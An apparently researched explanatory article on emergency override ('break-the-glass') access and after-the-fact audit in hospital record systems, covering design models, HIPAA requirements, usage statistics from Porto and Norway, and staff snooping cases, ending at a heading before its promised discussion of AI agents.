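# Break-the-glass access and retrospective audit in electronic health records, and whether the model suits AI agents

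## Why hospitals grant wide access and check afterwards

An electronic health record system (EHR) holds a hospital's patient records. Hospitals commonly let clinicians open far more records than those of their own patients, and look for misuse afterwards. A break-the-glass override lets a user open a blocked or flagged record on their own authority, usually after seeing a warning and stating a reason. Retrospective audit means checking past accesses to decide whether each was proper. In computer security more generally, an administrator more often decides beforehand who may see what, and the system refuses everyone else. Organisations that deploy AI agents now face the same choice between the two approaches. These agents are systems built on a language model that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a record search, with limited human direction.

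### One patient, one day

Suppose a seventy-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department at ten in the morning, confused and with chest pain. A registration clerk opens her record to confirm who she is. The triage nurse reads her allergies and current medicines, and the emergency physician reads her past admissions before ordering blood tests and a CT scan. A laboratory technician enters the results. A radiographer checks her kidney function, because the contrast dye for the scan can harm weak kidneys, and a radiologist in another building compares the new images with old ones. By mid-afternoon she has a bed on a medical ward, where a resident (a doctor in specialist training), a nurse and a pharmacist all need her record. The resident asks a cardiologist for an opinion, and the cardiologist needs the record too. At eight in the evening the night nurse and the night doctor take over.

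By midnight, twelve people had opened the patient's record, and nobody could have predicted at nine that morning who they would be. Each had a treatment relationship with the patient or a supporting task in her care, which made their access legitimate.

Least privilege, the usual rule in computer security, is the rule that a user or program should hold only the permissions its task needs. If the hospital applied it strictly, each of the twelve would have permission to open only this record, perhaps only part of it, and only for the hours in which they needed it. Hospitals generally grant permissions by job instead, which is called role-based access control. Every nurse gets the access nurses need, and every radiologist gets the access radiologists need. But a nurse's role doesn't show which patients she is treating. To check that, the hospital has the access log, which lists who opened which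 record, when, and what they did in it.

### Where advance rules run out

Each record could instead carry a list of the people who may read it. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson proposed this in his security policy for medical systems, where the section *Access control* gives the example of a record that Dr Jones, Dr Smith and Nurse Young may read. The engineering argument for keeping the list with the record is that a doctor has many more patients than a patient has doctors, so the list stays short. That holds well for a family practice. On a hospital ward the list is still short at any one moment, but someone has to keep updating it, and the person best placed to do so is usually busy with the patient.

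A treatment relationship can exist before there are data to prove it, and sometimes the data never arrive. Residents rotate between departments every few weeks or months. A doctor on cross-cover looks after a colleague's patients for a night without ever being recorded as their doctor. A consultation may begin as a question in a corridor, with a formal request entered hours later or not at all. An unconscious patient cannot name her doctor or consent to a new one.

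A hospital can still infer a good deal about who is treating whom from what staff have already entered for other purposes. *Dataprotection in Hospitals* (Van den Bosch, 2008), a set of slides by the chief information officer of the Belgian university hospital UZ Leuven, describes a system that did this. It matched the patient's location with the user's ward or department, and looked for an appointment, a planned operation, a requested examination, or a request to another physician to look into the case. A physician's active relationship with a patient usually ended with a validated report, followed by a grace period. If the system found any of these links, the record opened normally. Otherwise, the user could override the block by giving a reason.

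Van den Bosch states that "need to know" is not an algorithm. The system deduces who needs access from registered data, not intentions, so it cannot distinguish a doctor who is about to join a case from one who is curious. The deduction also depends on every relevant system feeding the same checks. Laboratory, radiology and chemotherapy software often came from outside suppliers, and copying the access data into each product was impractical because there was too much of it and it changed too fast. Leuven preferred to embed those products in its main clinical application, which checked access first. The hospital had no data to deduce which outside referring physicians needed access, so it asked patients for consent, and 99.5% signed.

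Leuven's experience shows that advance rules can cover a lot of ordinary work if a hospital integrates its systems thoroughly. Some work still falls outside the rules, and stricter rules leave out more of it. Van den Bosch concludes that a hospital needs an override when its access control is strict but not when it is loose.

Other researchers wanted to improve advance rules rather than abandon them. Becker (2007), who studied the planned national record service of England's National Health Service, found plain role-based access control unsuitable because the confidentiality requirements were complex and kept changing with law, guidelines and ethical consensus. He wanted a more formal way of writing policy, since rules in ordinary language are ambiguous and incomplete. A Norwegian doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), drew on audit data, workshops, observation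 and interviews. It accepts that clinicians must be able to bypass the controls in an emergency, but mainly proposes fitting the controls to the process of care, using whatever information about that process the hospital already holds. Wide access is therefore one of several options, and the one that depends least on the hospital's data.

### The cost of refusing

Whatever rules a hospital writes, it has to decide what happens to the requests they do not cover. Suppose a user asks for a record and the system holds no evidence of a treatment relationship. Let p be the chance that the request is legitimate, H the harm of refusing a legitimate request, and D the harm of allowing an illegitimate one. Refusing costs pH on average and allowing costs (1 − p)D, so the hospital should allow the request when

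pH > (1 − p)D.

With p = 0.99, the condition becomes 0.99H > 0.01D, or D < 99H. Out of a thousand such requests, 990 come from people with a proper reason and ten from people without one. Refusing them all does 990H of harm, and granting them all does 10D. Refusal does less harm only if the average harm of an improper look is more than 99 times the average harm of turning away someone who needed the record.

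The break-even ratio drops from 99 to 9 if p is 0.9, and to 1 if p is 0.5. H and D also vary. H is small if a doctor who is refused access can phone a colleague and get the answer in a minute. It is larger when there is no other source, which is why Van den Bosch, arguing for the override, reminds his audience that the hospital no longer keeps information on paper. D may be small when someone glances at a stranger's blood pressure and large when they read a neighbour's psychiatric history. It also includes harm to care, because patients who distrust the system may withhold information from their doctors.

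A hospital therefore does better to apply the rule separately to each class of request. A night nurse who opens the record of a patient on the next ward probably has a reason, but the same inequality supports refusing a billing clerk who tries to open a colleague's psychiatric notes, since the clerk probably has none.

Later review affects the calculation through p. If the prospect of an audit deters five of the ten improper users, the harm from open access falls from 10D to 5D, and the break-even ratio rises from 99 to 198. D stays the same for the patients whose records the other five open, because an employee who has read a diagnosis still knows it after the hospital dismisses them and apologises to the patient.

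### Optimistic security

Computer scientists had worked on the general form of this trade-off before most hospitals had to face it. In *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, Povey (1999) complained that security systems rarely consider the risks of not granting access. In his example, an employee with a deadline arrives early and cannot print a proposal because someone has changed the printer configuration, and the system administrator cannot be found. The employee should not normally be able to edit the configuration file, but in this case refusing access does more damage than granting it.

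Povey sorts actions into three kinds. The policy expressly allows legitimate actions and expressly forbids dangerous ones. Questionable actions fall between the two: they may be proper, but they need privileges the user does not normally hold. A conventional, "pessimistic" system allows only legitimate actions, while an "optimistic" one refuses only dangerous actions, then grants and logs the rest for an administrator to judge later. Povey called the general approach optimistic security in a workshop paper of the same year.

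Povey's approach requires that users be generally trustworthy, that questionable actions rarely be needed, and that an administrator be able to recover from the damage. To make recovery possible, every permitted operation must have a compensating operation that returns the data to a valid state, and an append-only log (one that users can add to but not alter) must hold enough information to run it. His prototype for the Solaris operating system, called tudo, copied a file before a user modified it, recorded the differences, and could restore the original afterwards. Povey suggests that this approach may suit health care better than strict control, because the work is collaborative and urgent, but that the risk of fraud in accounting favours strict control.

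The recommendation is sound for writing in a record. Van den Bosch reports that the Leuven database never truly deleted anything. Each correction left the old entry in place with a time and a username, so staff could reconstruct the data as it stood at any past moment. A wrong or malicious entry was therefore reversible, much as Povey requires. The recommendation is harder to apply to reading, because Povey offers no compensating operation for a disclosure. He built on a model designed to protect the integrity of commercial data, whereas military models focus on preventing disclosure. He found gaps even in protecting integrity. If a user briefly loosens the permissions on an important file, the administrator can restore them but can never be sure what the user did in the meantime. Povey also reports that building the prototype taught him respect for least privilege.

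In *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, Peisert and Bishop (2010) later described the problem in security terms, saying that too little access amounts to a denial of service against people trying to do their jobs, while too much makes breaches more likely. They judged that break-the-glass techniques had reduced the problem but left gaps.

### Audit-based compliance control

The fullest version of the idea for hospitals came from the Netherlands. In *Audit-based Compliance Control (AC2) for EHR Systems*, Dekker, den Hartog and Etalle propose that the system check only the user's identity and basic authorisation before granting access, and test compliance with the detailed policy afterwards. When an auditor selects an access, the user must submit a formal proof that the hospital's policy permitted it, using the policy and entries in the user's own log. One program helps the user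 find the proof, and a second, much simpler program checks it.

In their example, David is the regular doctor of a patient named Alice. The hospital's policy allows doctors to read and update the medical section of their own patients' records. David has logged that he received this policy and that Alice became his patient, and he can use those two entries to prove that he was entitled to read her file.

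Then Alice arrives ill while David is off duty. Another doctor, Diana, reads her record, updates it, and tells a nurse, Natalie, to give her a medicine. Neither has the proper authorisation, because Alice has not been registered as Diana's patient and Natalie has no recorded instruction from Diana. Under AC2 both go ahead anyway. Half an hour later, when Alice feels better, she authorises Diana, and at the end of the shift Diana records the instruction to Natalie. Both can now account for what they did if an auditor asks.

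The scenario works because Alice recovers and cooperates. If she had died or stayed unconscious, Diana would have lacked the log entry her proof depends on, and an auditor would have had to rely on judgment. A formal proof also depends on reliable log entries, so Dekker and colleagues ask for time-stamps, protection against tampering, and a secure device that stops users from forging their own logs. They also require that users cannot vanish after an improper act, which an employment contract normally ensures.

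Dekker and colleagues concede that auditing afterwards does not prevent misbehaviour, and so cannot give the guarantees that a military system needs. They also do not set an audit probability, the chance that a human examines a given access. They leave auditors to decide which actions to check and when, although a user who expects no audit has little reason to keep proofs ready.

They also argue that American law tolerates the first gap, because it does not require a hospital to eliminate every risk of an "incidental" disclosure. This argument is weak because an incidental disclosure is a by-product of a permitted one, such as a conversation that a visitor overhears at a nursing station. An employee who deliberately opens a neighbour's file does not fit that definition. The law does leave room for wide access, but on other grounds.

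### What US law requires

The governing statute is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has issued regulations under it, including the Security Rule, which covers how electronic health data must be protected, and the Privacy Rule, which covers who may use and disclose health information.

Under the Security Rule's technical provisions (eCFR, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, text current on 9 July 2026), a hospital must limit access to the "persons or software programs" to which it has granted access rights. It must give each user a unique name or number, so that it can trace activity to an individual. It must also have a procedure for obtaining necessary records in an emergency, and audit controls, which are mechanisms that "record and examine" activity in its systems. The rule's administrative provisions require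 hospitals to regularly review records of system activity, such as audit logs and access reports, and to apply appropriate sanctions to staff who break the security policies (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021).

These provisions leave much of the design open. The emergency provision requires a procedure but does not specify an override screen or any other form. The review provision uses the word "regularly" but sets neither an interval nor a share of accesses that a human must examine. HHS (2021) confirms that a hospital may base access on role, user, or other attributes, or use any other mechanism it deems appropriate.

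The Privacy Rule's "minimum necessary" standard requires hospitals to limit the use and disclosure of health information to what is needed for the purpose. Treatment is only partly exempt, although people often say the standard doesn't apply to it. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, and a provider's requests for that purpose, but not uses inside the hospital. HHS's FAQ answer *Won't HIPAA's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery of quality health care* states explicitly that uses for treatment are not exempt.

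The difference is smaller in practice, because the standard lets the hospital judge which staff need which information. Its policies must identify the classes of staff who need access, the kinds of information they need and the conditions that apply. The hospital may let doctors, nurses and others involved in treatment see the entire record as needed, provided it states this explicitly in its policies and justifies it. HHS does not require the hospital to review each use. An American hospital can therefore lawfully grant wide access by role, but this does not permit staff to open records without a work reason.

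HHS proposed extensive changes to the Security Rule in January 2025 and had not adopted them by July 2026. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026), a law firm's client alert, reports that the government's regulatory agenda lists the proposal as a "long-term action" and has moved the projected date from May 2026 to July 2027. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) points out that these dates are planning estimates. Hospitals still operate under the existing rule. The Privacy Rule is on a separate schedule, and Alston & Bird (2026), writing in July, expected changes to it in August 2026.

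## How an emergency override works and how often it is used

US law leaves the design of an override to each hospital. The Hospital São João in Porto, the second largest in Portugal, has a simple and well-documented one. A 2005 Portuguese law restricts genetic information to a defined group of health professionals, and in May 2009 the hospital added an override to every report its system had tagged as genetic. *From Legislation to Practice*, by Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, describes what happens when a doctor outside the group tries to open such a report.

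### One override from start to finish

Suppose a haematologist clicks on a tagged laboratory report. The system checks her username and password and fetches her profile, which holds her role's permissions and shows whether she may use the override. If she is one of the eleven doctors the hospital's ethics commission had authorised to read genetic reports, the report opens at once. If she isn't, a window appears with a warning that she lacks authorisation, a reference to the law, and a notice of the possible consequences of continuing.

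She can turn back, or give a reason and continue. The window offers two preset reasons: that she belongs or should belong to the authorised group, or that she needs the report urgently but has no permission. She can also type her own. When she confirms, the system displays the report without requiring anyone else's approval.

The system adds an entry to a special audit table whether or not the doctor goes on to open the report. The entry identifies her and the report, and records the time of the warning, her answer, the reason she chose and any text she typed. Once a week the system emails a summary to her superior, who can ask her to justify the access or can begin disciplinary action.

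Other hospitals add further steps. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access control in hospital records, lists the common safeguards on emergency access. The user states a reason and re-enters their password. They then see only part of the record, have to repeat the override to see another part, and lose access after a set time.

Re-entering the password is useful on a ward where several people share a computer, because a colleague may have walked away without logging out. The log would then record the access under that colleague's name, which is worse than no entry because it directs the reviewer to an innocent person. *Fact sheet 14*, Norwegian guidance on access control, calls for authentication that makes the log show who actually had access.

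Hospitals also differ in whom they notify of an override and how fast. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, mentions alerting a responsible person by email, text message or phone call at the moment of the override, so that person can ask about it while everyone still remembers the case. In Norway patients can also find out, because the law entitles them to see who has opened their record.

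The last step is the review. Hystad writes that the Norwegian health sector's security code requires hospitals to follow up every use of emergency access as a deviation from normal practice. Hospitals must also check these accesses for abuse and treat clear misuse as a data breach, according to *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021).

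### Permit with obligations

Access-control software usually gives one of two answers to a request, permit or deny. An override adds "permit with obligations". For a given user, record and moment, the system will

- permit, if an ordinary rule covers the request;
- deny, if no ordinary rule covers it and the user may not override;
- permit with obligations, if no ordinary rule covers it and the user may override.

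Povey's "questionable" actions fall under the last of these.

Software can enforce some of the obligations by itself, for example by withholding the report until the user types a reason, showing only one part of the record, and closing the access after an hour. Even these controls need testing. In Porto, where a reason was compulsory, Ferreira and colleagues found six overrides with an empty reason and suspected that users had entered only spaces.

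The user gets the data immediately, but somebody else has to review the access later. If that review never happens, the override is no more than an ordinary permission with an extra click. The Porto design included a weekly email to superiors from the start. After more than three and a half years of use, Ferreira and colleagues still listed as open questions whether anyone was following up the justifications and, if so, who, when and how.

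### What sets it off

Section one compared the harm of refusing a legitimate request with the harm of allowing an improper one. It used p for the chance that a request is legitimate and D for the harm of an improper look. A hospital has reason to add an override when p is lower than usual or D is higher, but not by enough to justify refusal. The triggers hospitals use are rough signs that p is lower or D is higher.

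A missing treatment relationship suggests a lower p. The record system DIPS, from Norway's largest supplier to hospitals, checks for a link between user and patient much as Leuven's did. If it finds none, the user has to pick a purpose from a list, according to Hystad. The list includes a consultation on another ward, a test result from outside, an enquiry from the patient or a relative, teaching, research, quality control, and a request for documents from an insurer.

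Almost none of these purposes are emergencies. DIPS therefore separates this everyday override, which it labels "green light", from a "blue light" override for emergencies. The blue-light user types a reason and usually gets all of the patient's medical data, although the hospital can exclude types of document and decide which psychiatric notes staff on other wards may open. DIPS logs the two kinds of override separately, which makes review much easier because the few claimed emergencies are not mixed in with the many overrides for routine work such as insurance letters.

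For genetic and psychiatric data, a tag on the document triggers the access barrier, which can stop even a clinician who is plainly treating the patient. The barrier doesn't protect sensitive documents that haven't been tagged. The Porto record system went into use in 2004, but the hospital only began tagging genetic reports in November 2007, so the studies there don't cover genetic reports from the first three years.

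A particular person's record is flagged because it tempts people to look. More people are curious about a politician or a colleague than about a stranger, so p falls for anyone with no evident reason to look. D may also rise, because a nurse who reads a colleague's notes will see that colleague at work.

Overriding a patient's own block calls for the most caution. Norwegian patients can have all or part of their record blocked, for one user or several, permanently or for a period. In DIPS the block takes precedence over the ordinary rules, but a hospital may let certain users open blocked documents for patient safety. Doing so sets aside a decision the patient has made, perhaps about that particular user, whereas overriding a missing treatment relationship corrects a gap in the hospital's data. "I needed it for treatment" is a weak reason to override a block when the patient has already considered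 that use and refused it.

Records shared between organisations pose the opposite difficulty. The hospital that holds the record often has no data on who is treating the patient elsewhere, so it can't judge p. In *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, the American Medical Association (AMA) considers the override effective here, for example when an outside emergency department opens a sensitive record. The outside user must document a clinical reason, which may be the only evidence the home hospital receives.

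### The dispute over employees' records

The American Medical Association (AMA) is much less supportive of overrides on the records of a hospital's own staff. Many hospital employees and their relatives are patients where the employee works, and some hospitals put all of these patients' records behind an override. The AMA points out that HIPAA does not require this, and that a hospital may find other ways to protect the records.

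The AMA objects that a clinician who treats an employee has to authenticate again and document a reason, and that these steps take time from care over the years the employee remains a patient. It recommends that hospitals drop the blanket rule and flag only the records of employees who ask for it. It adds that state law, and federal rules on behavioural health and substance use records, may require more. It gives no figures for the number of extra steps or the time they take.

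The privacy case for the blanket rule is that it covers employees who would not or could not ask for a flag. An opt-in protects only those who know the option exists, think of it before they fall ill, and don't mind telling the hospital that they distrust their colleagues. An employee who arrives unconscious after an overdose cannot request it then. Also, if only five of two thousand employees have opted in, a curious colleague who sees the warning can infer that the patient was worried about something, whereas a warning on all two thousand records reveals only that the patient works there.

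By the AMA's own description, the override warning appears to people who are not on the patient's care team. If the hospital's care-team list were always accurate, treating clinicians would never see the warning, and the blanket rule of flagging every employee's record would cause almost no disruption. The rule interrupts treating clinicians when the list is out of date, as it is for a cross-covering doctor or a cardiologist whom a resident consults in a corridor. A hospital could measure this within a month by counting how many overrides on employees' records came from people who were treating the employee. If most did, the AMA's objection has merit at that hospital, though correcting the care-team data would address it as well as removing the flags would.

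### Genetic reports in Porto

Farinha and colleagues first counted how often the Porto override was used after it had been running for fifteen weeks. Doctors outside the authorised group had tried to open genetic reports 385 times. They used the override 208 times (54%) and gave up the other 177 times. Authorised doctors had made only 86 attempts. Half of those who overrode the block chose the preset reason of urgency, 18% said they should belong to the authorised group, and the rest wrote their own reason.

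The hospital had logs from the same weeks of 2008, when anyone could open these reports without a warning. Farinha and colleagues report that unauthorised accesses fell from 17% to 11% of the available genetic reports, and they credit the override. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the collection of reports had tripled, from 1,093 to 3,274. Doctors presumably read new reports more often than old ones, so the percentage would have dropped without any override. The number of unauthorised accesses rose from about 186 (17% of 1,093) to 208 completed overrides a year later, and the number of unauthorised people who tried to open reports rose from 72 to 130.

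Ferreira and colleagues continued the count to December 2012. By then, unauthorised users had made 5,608 attempts and completed 3,071 of them, or 55%. Unauthorised users opened genetic reports about 47 times a month before the override was introduced and about 70 times a month afterwards, when the collection of reports was larger.

The logs also show that unauthorised users made 842 of the 1,001 accesses (84%) in the eighteen months before the override. In the forty-four months after it, they made 3,071 of the 3,638 completed accesses (also 84%), so most access to these reports was through the override rather than official permission.

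The 2,537 abandoned attempts are harder to interpret. Ferreira and colleagues describe them as accesses that the override prevented, but users pressed the button that declines the report in only 171 of them and closed the window in the other 2,366. In the first fifteen weeks, by contrast, 156 users chose "no" and 21 closed the browser. If both counts are right, users pressed the button only about fifteen times in the following forty months. The hospital may have changed the window or the way it recorded answers, or the labels may be swapped in one of the two papers.

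Someone who chooses "no" has decided not to look, but someone who closes the window may think the program has failed and try again. Both Porto papers raise that possibility. It is more plausible because the heaviest users also quit often. One of them abandoned 67 of 134 attempts in the first two years and 61 of 125 in the next two. This doctor is unlikely to have been deterred about half the time for four years, so the number of prevented accesses is probably well below 2,537.

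The reasons users gave became formulaic. Over the whole period, users chose urgency for 40% of overrides and membership of the authorised group for 27%, and typed their own text for the remaining 33%. Of the three heaviest users, one claimed membership in all 131 overrides, another chose urgency in 134 of 137, and the third typed, in 124 of 126, that they had ordered the patient's test. This repetition doesn't prove misuse, since a doctor who orders genetic tests every week would truthfully give the same reason every week. But a superior who keeps reading the same reason can't tell from it whether a particular access was proper.

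### One month in Central Norway

Porto's override covered one kind of report, while hospitals in Central Norway used theirs across the whole record. The Norwegian logs are the best-known evidence of how common overrides can become. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) analysed logs from a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions to its role-based rules. According to Hystad, the logs covered one month at eight hospitals using Siemens' DocuLive system.

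Much as DIPS does, DocuLive had two overrides, emergency access and *aktualisering* (Norwegian for "actualisation"). Actualisation was for lawful, normal needs that the rules did not cover. Hystad reports that staff used actualisation 54,096 times in the month, or in 17% of all record openings, and emergency access 67 times, or in 0.07%.

These figures cannot all be right. If 54,096 is 17% of all accesses, staff opened records about 318,000 times, but if 67 is 0.07% of them, staff did so only about 96,000 times. Hystad's numbers are most likely counts of patients. In other published figures for the study, there were 99,352 patients, and about 54% of them had their record opened by self-authorisation during the month. Hystad's 54,096 is 54% of 99,352, and 67 is 0.07% of it, so staff probably opened 54,096 patients' records through actualisation and 67 through emergency access. The 17% may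 still be a share of accesses. The other published figures include more than 295,000 uses of self-authorisation, by 43% of the 12,258 users, and if those were 17% of accesses, the hospitals' staff opened records about 1.7 million times that month.

On this reading, about 5,300 people used the override an average of 56 times each, or nearly twice a day. Actualisation was used for about 800 times as many patients as emergency access. Most overrides in these hospitals were unrelated to emergencies, and Rostad and Edsberg concluded that they were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions.

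They also judged that nobody could feasibly audit the log for misuse, because it was too large and the reasons entered were ready-made or uninformative. At two minutes per entry, reviewing 295,000 overrides would take about 9,800 hours, which is a month's work for some 65 people. That time would often be wasted, because a reviewer can't check a reason like "Needed for treatment", and a snooper would enter the same thing. If a doctor writes that a named colleague on the surgical ward asked for an opinion, the reviewer can ask the colleague or look for a note in the record.

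The region was not unusual. Hystad cites a project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, where actualisation accounted for about 15% of the documents that staff opened. A third of the people who used it most did not consciously choose a reason from the list. Of the seventeen frequent users whom the project's staff interviewed, about half found the step irritating, and the other half said one gets used to it.

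### How routine use weakens the signal

An override is supposed to mark the accesses that deserve a second look. Staff at Rikshospitalet made more than a million look-ups in October 2010, far too many to check, and Hystad reports that Norwegian hospitals often examined only the override logs. That leaves roughly a sixth of the look-ups, which is still too many.

The smaller set of override records is also a poor guide to misuse. In a hypothetical million accesses, 1,000 are improper and all of those require an override. If 17% of the proper accesses also required one, the log would contain about 170,000 proper overrides, and a reviewer would have to read about 170 entries to find one improper access. If only one in a thousand proper accesses required an override, the log would contain about 1,000 proper overrides, and about half the entries would be improper accesses.

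The two hospitals have the same number of snoopers and differ only in how often honest staff have to use the override. Assuming that every snooper needs an override is also optimistic. Under wide role-based access, many already have ordinary permission to open the record they want, and the override log doesn't include those accesses.

Routine use also changes how users respond to the warning. A nurse who sees it twice a year takes it as a sign that the record is unusual, but if she sees it twice a day, she concludes that the system is badly configured and learns to click through it. Routine use also gives snoopers some cover, since an override with the reason "urgent" stands out in a log of 67 entries but not in one of 295,000.

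A hospital could sample the log instead of reading all of it. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian simulation study, found that its simulated large hospital could not feasibly audit the complete override log under role-based access control, and that checking even a few percent of the entries was a very large job. Software can help choose which entries to read, but it has to sort through the same large number of proper overrides.

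### Repairing permissions from the override log

Override logs can show where the ordinary access rules are wrong, even when they are useless for catching snoopers. In Norway, Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons staff recorded for overrides pointed to needs the hospitals could have met without one. They suggested more structured and detailed logging so that hospitals could use the logs to find such needs.

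In 525 of Porto's 3,071 overrides (17%), for example, the user typed that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. The hospital could add a rule that the doctor who orders a genetic test may open the result. The system could check the request against the order, which is better evidence than a typed claim. Those 525 overrides would then disappear from the log, and the third of the heavy users described above would have almost none left.

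*Experience-Based Access Management* (Gunter, Liebovitz and Malin, 2011) turned this kind of repair into a general method. It distinguishes the ideal access model, which is what professional and legal standards would allow, from the enforced model, which is what the hospital's system actually allows. The two always differ somewhat. The method's main component is a third model, of expected access, which represents the differences using access logs and other operational data. Managers use it to bring the enforced rules closer to the ideal ones, and repeat the process as the hospital changes. One supporting technique for health care is "access rules informed by probabilities". The project's web page, University of Illinois' *Experience-Based Access Management (EBAM)*, lists later papers from the group, including one from 2013 on revising role definitions according to the permissions that people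 invoke.

The ideal model has to come from a source other than the log, because the log includes improper access. If clerks in one department regularly look up their neighbours, a program that learns only from the log will classify those lookups as necessary for the job. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide which frequent overrides reflect a real need.

Sometimes the authority to decide who has access lies outside the hospital. Portuguese law reserves genetic data for professionals whose specialty relates directly to genetics, and a doctor who orders a test to investigate a blood clot may not qualify. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the legislation may not match how care works in practice, and they want the ethics committee and the hospital's board to review who belongs to the authorised group. Such a review can be slow. The hospital took four years and four months to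 turn the law into a working override. The programming was quick, but according to Farinha and colleagues, defining the rules took two years and five months of that time.

A hospital can also get rid of overrides by giving everyone more access. In 2012, Sørlandet hospital in southern Norway introduced "decision-based" access, which ties permission to a decision about the patient's care, such as a referral or a planned follow-up. Hystad, who studied the hospital, reports that DIPS could not fit the permissions to every user's work and that staff found the frequent overrides cumbersome. The hospital responded by granting wider permissions than it had wanted. Its override log presumably became shorter and easier to audit, but only because some accesses no longer required an override. A drop in overrides is therefore an improvement only if the hospital can identify the rule that now permits those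 accesses.

Decision-based access is a more careful fix because it follows the process of care, as *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* recommended. According to the Norwegian simulation, moving from role-based to decision-based access should make auditing easier and save staff considerable time. The results so far are modest. Hystad questioned a panel of clinicians and a panel of system managers in several rounds, and they described much the same problems as earlier studies had. Access still didn't fit the process of care well enough, patient safety still required extensive use of overrides, and no one systematically followed up the long logs that resulted.

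### Limiting what an override opens

A hospital can also limit what each override exposes without reducing the number of overrides. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (March 2026) proposes this approach for cases in which the patient's explicit consent is unavailable. The proposed system would require verified evidence of an emergency, whereas in Porto the user's own statement was enough to open the report.

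The system uses the evidence to build a description of the emergency, and from that description it derives a signed token that states what the user may see and for how long. The component that controls access to the records then enforces the token. If the token covers recent cardiac tests for two hours, the user can open those tests only during that time and cannot open the psychiatric notes at all. Hospitals that make users repeat the override for each part of the record limit access in a similar but cruder way, but the user decides which part to open next.

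Deciding which data are relevant is hard before the doctors know what is wrong. The confused woman with chest pain in section one might have a heart problem, an infection, or a reaction to a psychiatric medicine. If the token covers only cardiac data, the doctors could miss the explanation, but a token that covers everything a confused patient might need will cover most of the record. Limiting the token works better for a narrow and well-understood emergency, such as a transfusion for which the doctor needs the patient's blood group and history of reactions.

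Verification is also risky. A person or system has to confirm the emergency within seconds, and if the confirmation fails, the hospital again refuses access to a doctor who may be right about the emergency. Hystad cites a survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers in which 26.5% said missing access had kept them from doing parts of their work. This happened even though overrides existed.

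The Norwegian figures also suggest that an override limited to true emergencies would handle only a small share of current override use. For nearly all the patients whose records staff opened by override, the reason was a consultation, a late test result or a letter to answer, not an emergency. If a hospital required all of those users to prove an emergency, ordinary work would stop, so it would first have to give them regular permission to open the records.

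## Snooping on celebrities, crime victims and acquaintances

When a hospital widens ordinary access to reduce overrides, it also lets more employees open records they have no reason to read. Snooping means using the access one has to open a record without a work reason. Most public knowledge of it comes from a few dozen named cases, which are a skewed sample because nearly all of them came to light only after someone thought to check the log.

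### Famous patients in American hospitals

Two of the best-known cases happened at the hospitals of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The singer Britney Spears entered UCLA's psychiatric hospital at the end of January 2008. In mid-March, the Los Angeles Times reported that UCLA was moving to dismiss at least thirteen employees and had suspended six more for looking at her record.

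The actress Farrah Fawcett had to uncover the leak of her medical information herself, after details of her cancer treatment kept appearing in the National Enquirer, a tabloid. When the cancer returned in 2007, she told almost nobody outside the hospital, and the tabloid had the story within days. UCLA then found that an administrative employee had repeatedly opened her record. Prosecutors said the tabloid had paid the employee at least $4,600, starting in 2006. The employee pleaded guilty in December 2008 to obtaining health information for commercial gain, but died before sentencing.

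In July 2011 UCLA agreed to pay HHS $865,500 and accept three years of outside monitoring to settle complaints made on behalf of two celebrity patients, whom HHS did not name. HHS had found that between 2005 and 2008 employees also looked repeatedly at the records of many other patients without a valid reason. HHS might never have learned about those patients without the celebrities' complaints.

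Hospitals acted faster in later cases. Becker's Hospital Review's *7 hospitals whose employees wrongfully viewed patient records* reports that Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago dismissed at least 50 staff in March 2019 for improperly viewing the actor Jussie Smollett's record, about two months after he went there at the end of January, having reported a street attack. George Floyd died in police custody in Minneapolis in May 2020, and an ambulance took him to Hennepin Healthcare's hospital. In July, Hennepin dismissed five employees for looking at the record of "a high profile patient", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *11 medical record snooping cases in 2020* (2020). Henry Mayo Newhall Hospital in California took about four months to dismiss several employees who had read the record of a teenager suspected of a school shooting.

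The employees these hospitals dismissed had working accounts. The short delays suggest that each hospital checked the log because the patient was in the news.

### Years of looking at unknown patients

The same lists from Becker's Hospital Review also include cases in which one employee opened the records of many patients who were not publicly known.

| Employer | Records opened by one employee | Period |
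|---|---|---|
| Kaiser (Mid-Atlantic states) | Radiology records of 2,756 people | 2012 to 2020 |
| Hawaii Pacific Health | Number not given | November 2014 to January 2020 |
| Lurie Children's Hospital, Chicago | More than 4,800 | November 2018 to February 2020 |
| Geisinger, Pennsylvania | More than 700 | June 2019 to June 2020 |

The Kaiser employee opened about one new patient's record a day for roughly eight years. Kaiser and Hawaii Pacific Health each dismissed the person responsible. Lurie cut off its employee's access in March 2020 and confirmed in May that the person no longer worked there.

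The contrast suggests that hospitals are more likely to audit a record when the patient is famous. When a celebrity is admitted, a privacy officer can check that one record and compare the manageable list of people who opened it with the team that provided the care. No similar check happens when an employee opens the record of a neighbour or an ex-partner. The patient is the person most likely to suspect snooping, but has usually never seen the access log. In one of the 2020 cases, a former patient of Huntsville Hospital in Alabama complained that an insurance auditor had looked at her record, and the hospital confirmed it by letter.

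Even the less conspicuous cases in the table are easier to notice than most. Each employee whose total is known opened hundreds or thousands of records, and an American hospital has to notify the press when a breach affects more than 500 residents of a state. A nurse who reads only her former husband's notes, three times in a year, leaves three log entries, and the hospital doesn't have to notify the press. Nobody knows how long such cases typically last, because undiscovered cases have no known end date.

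### The Nottingham victims

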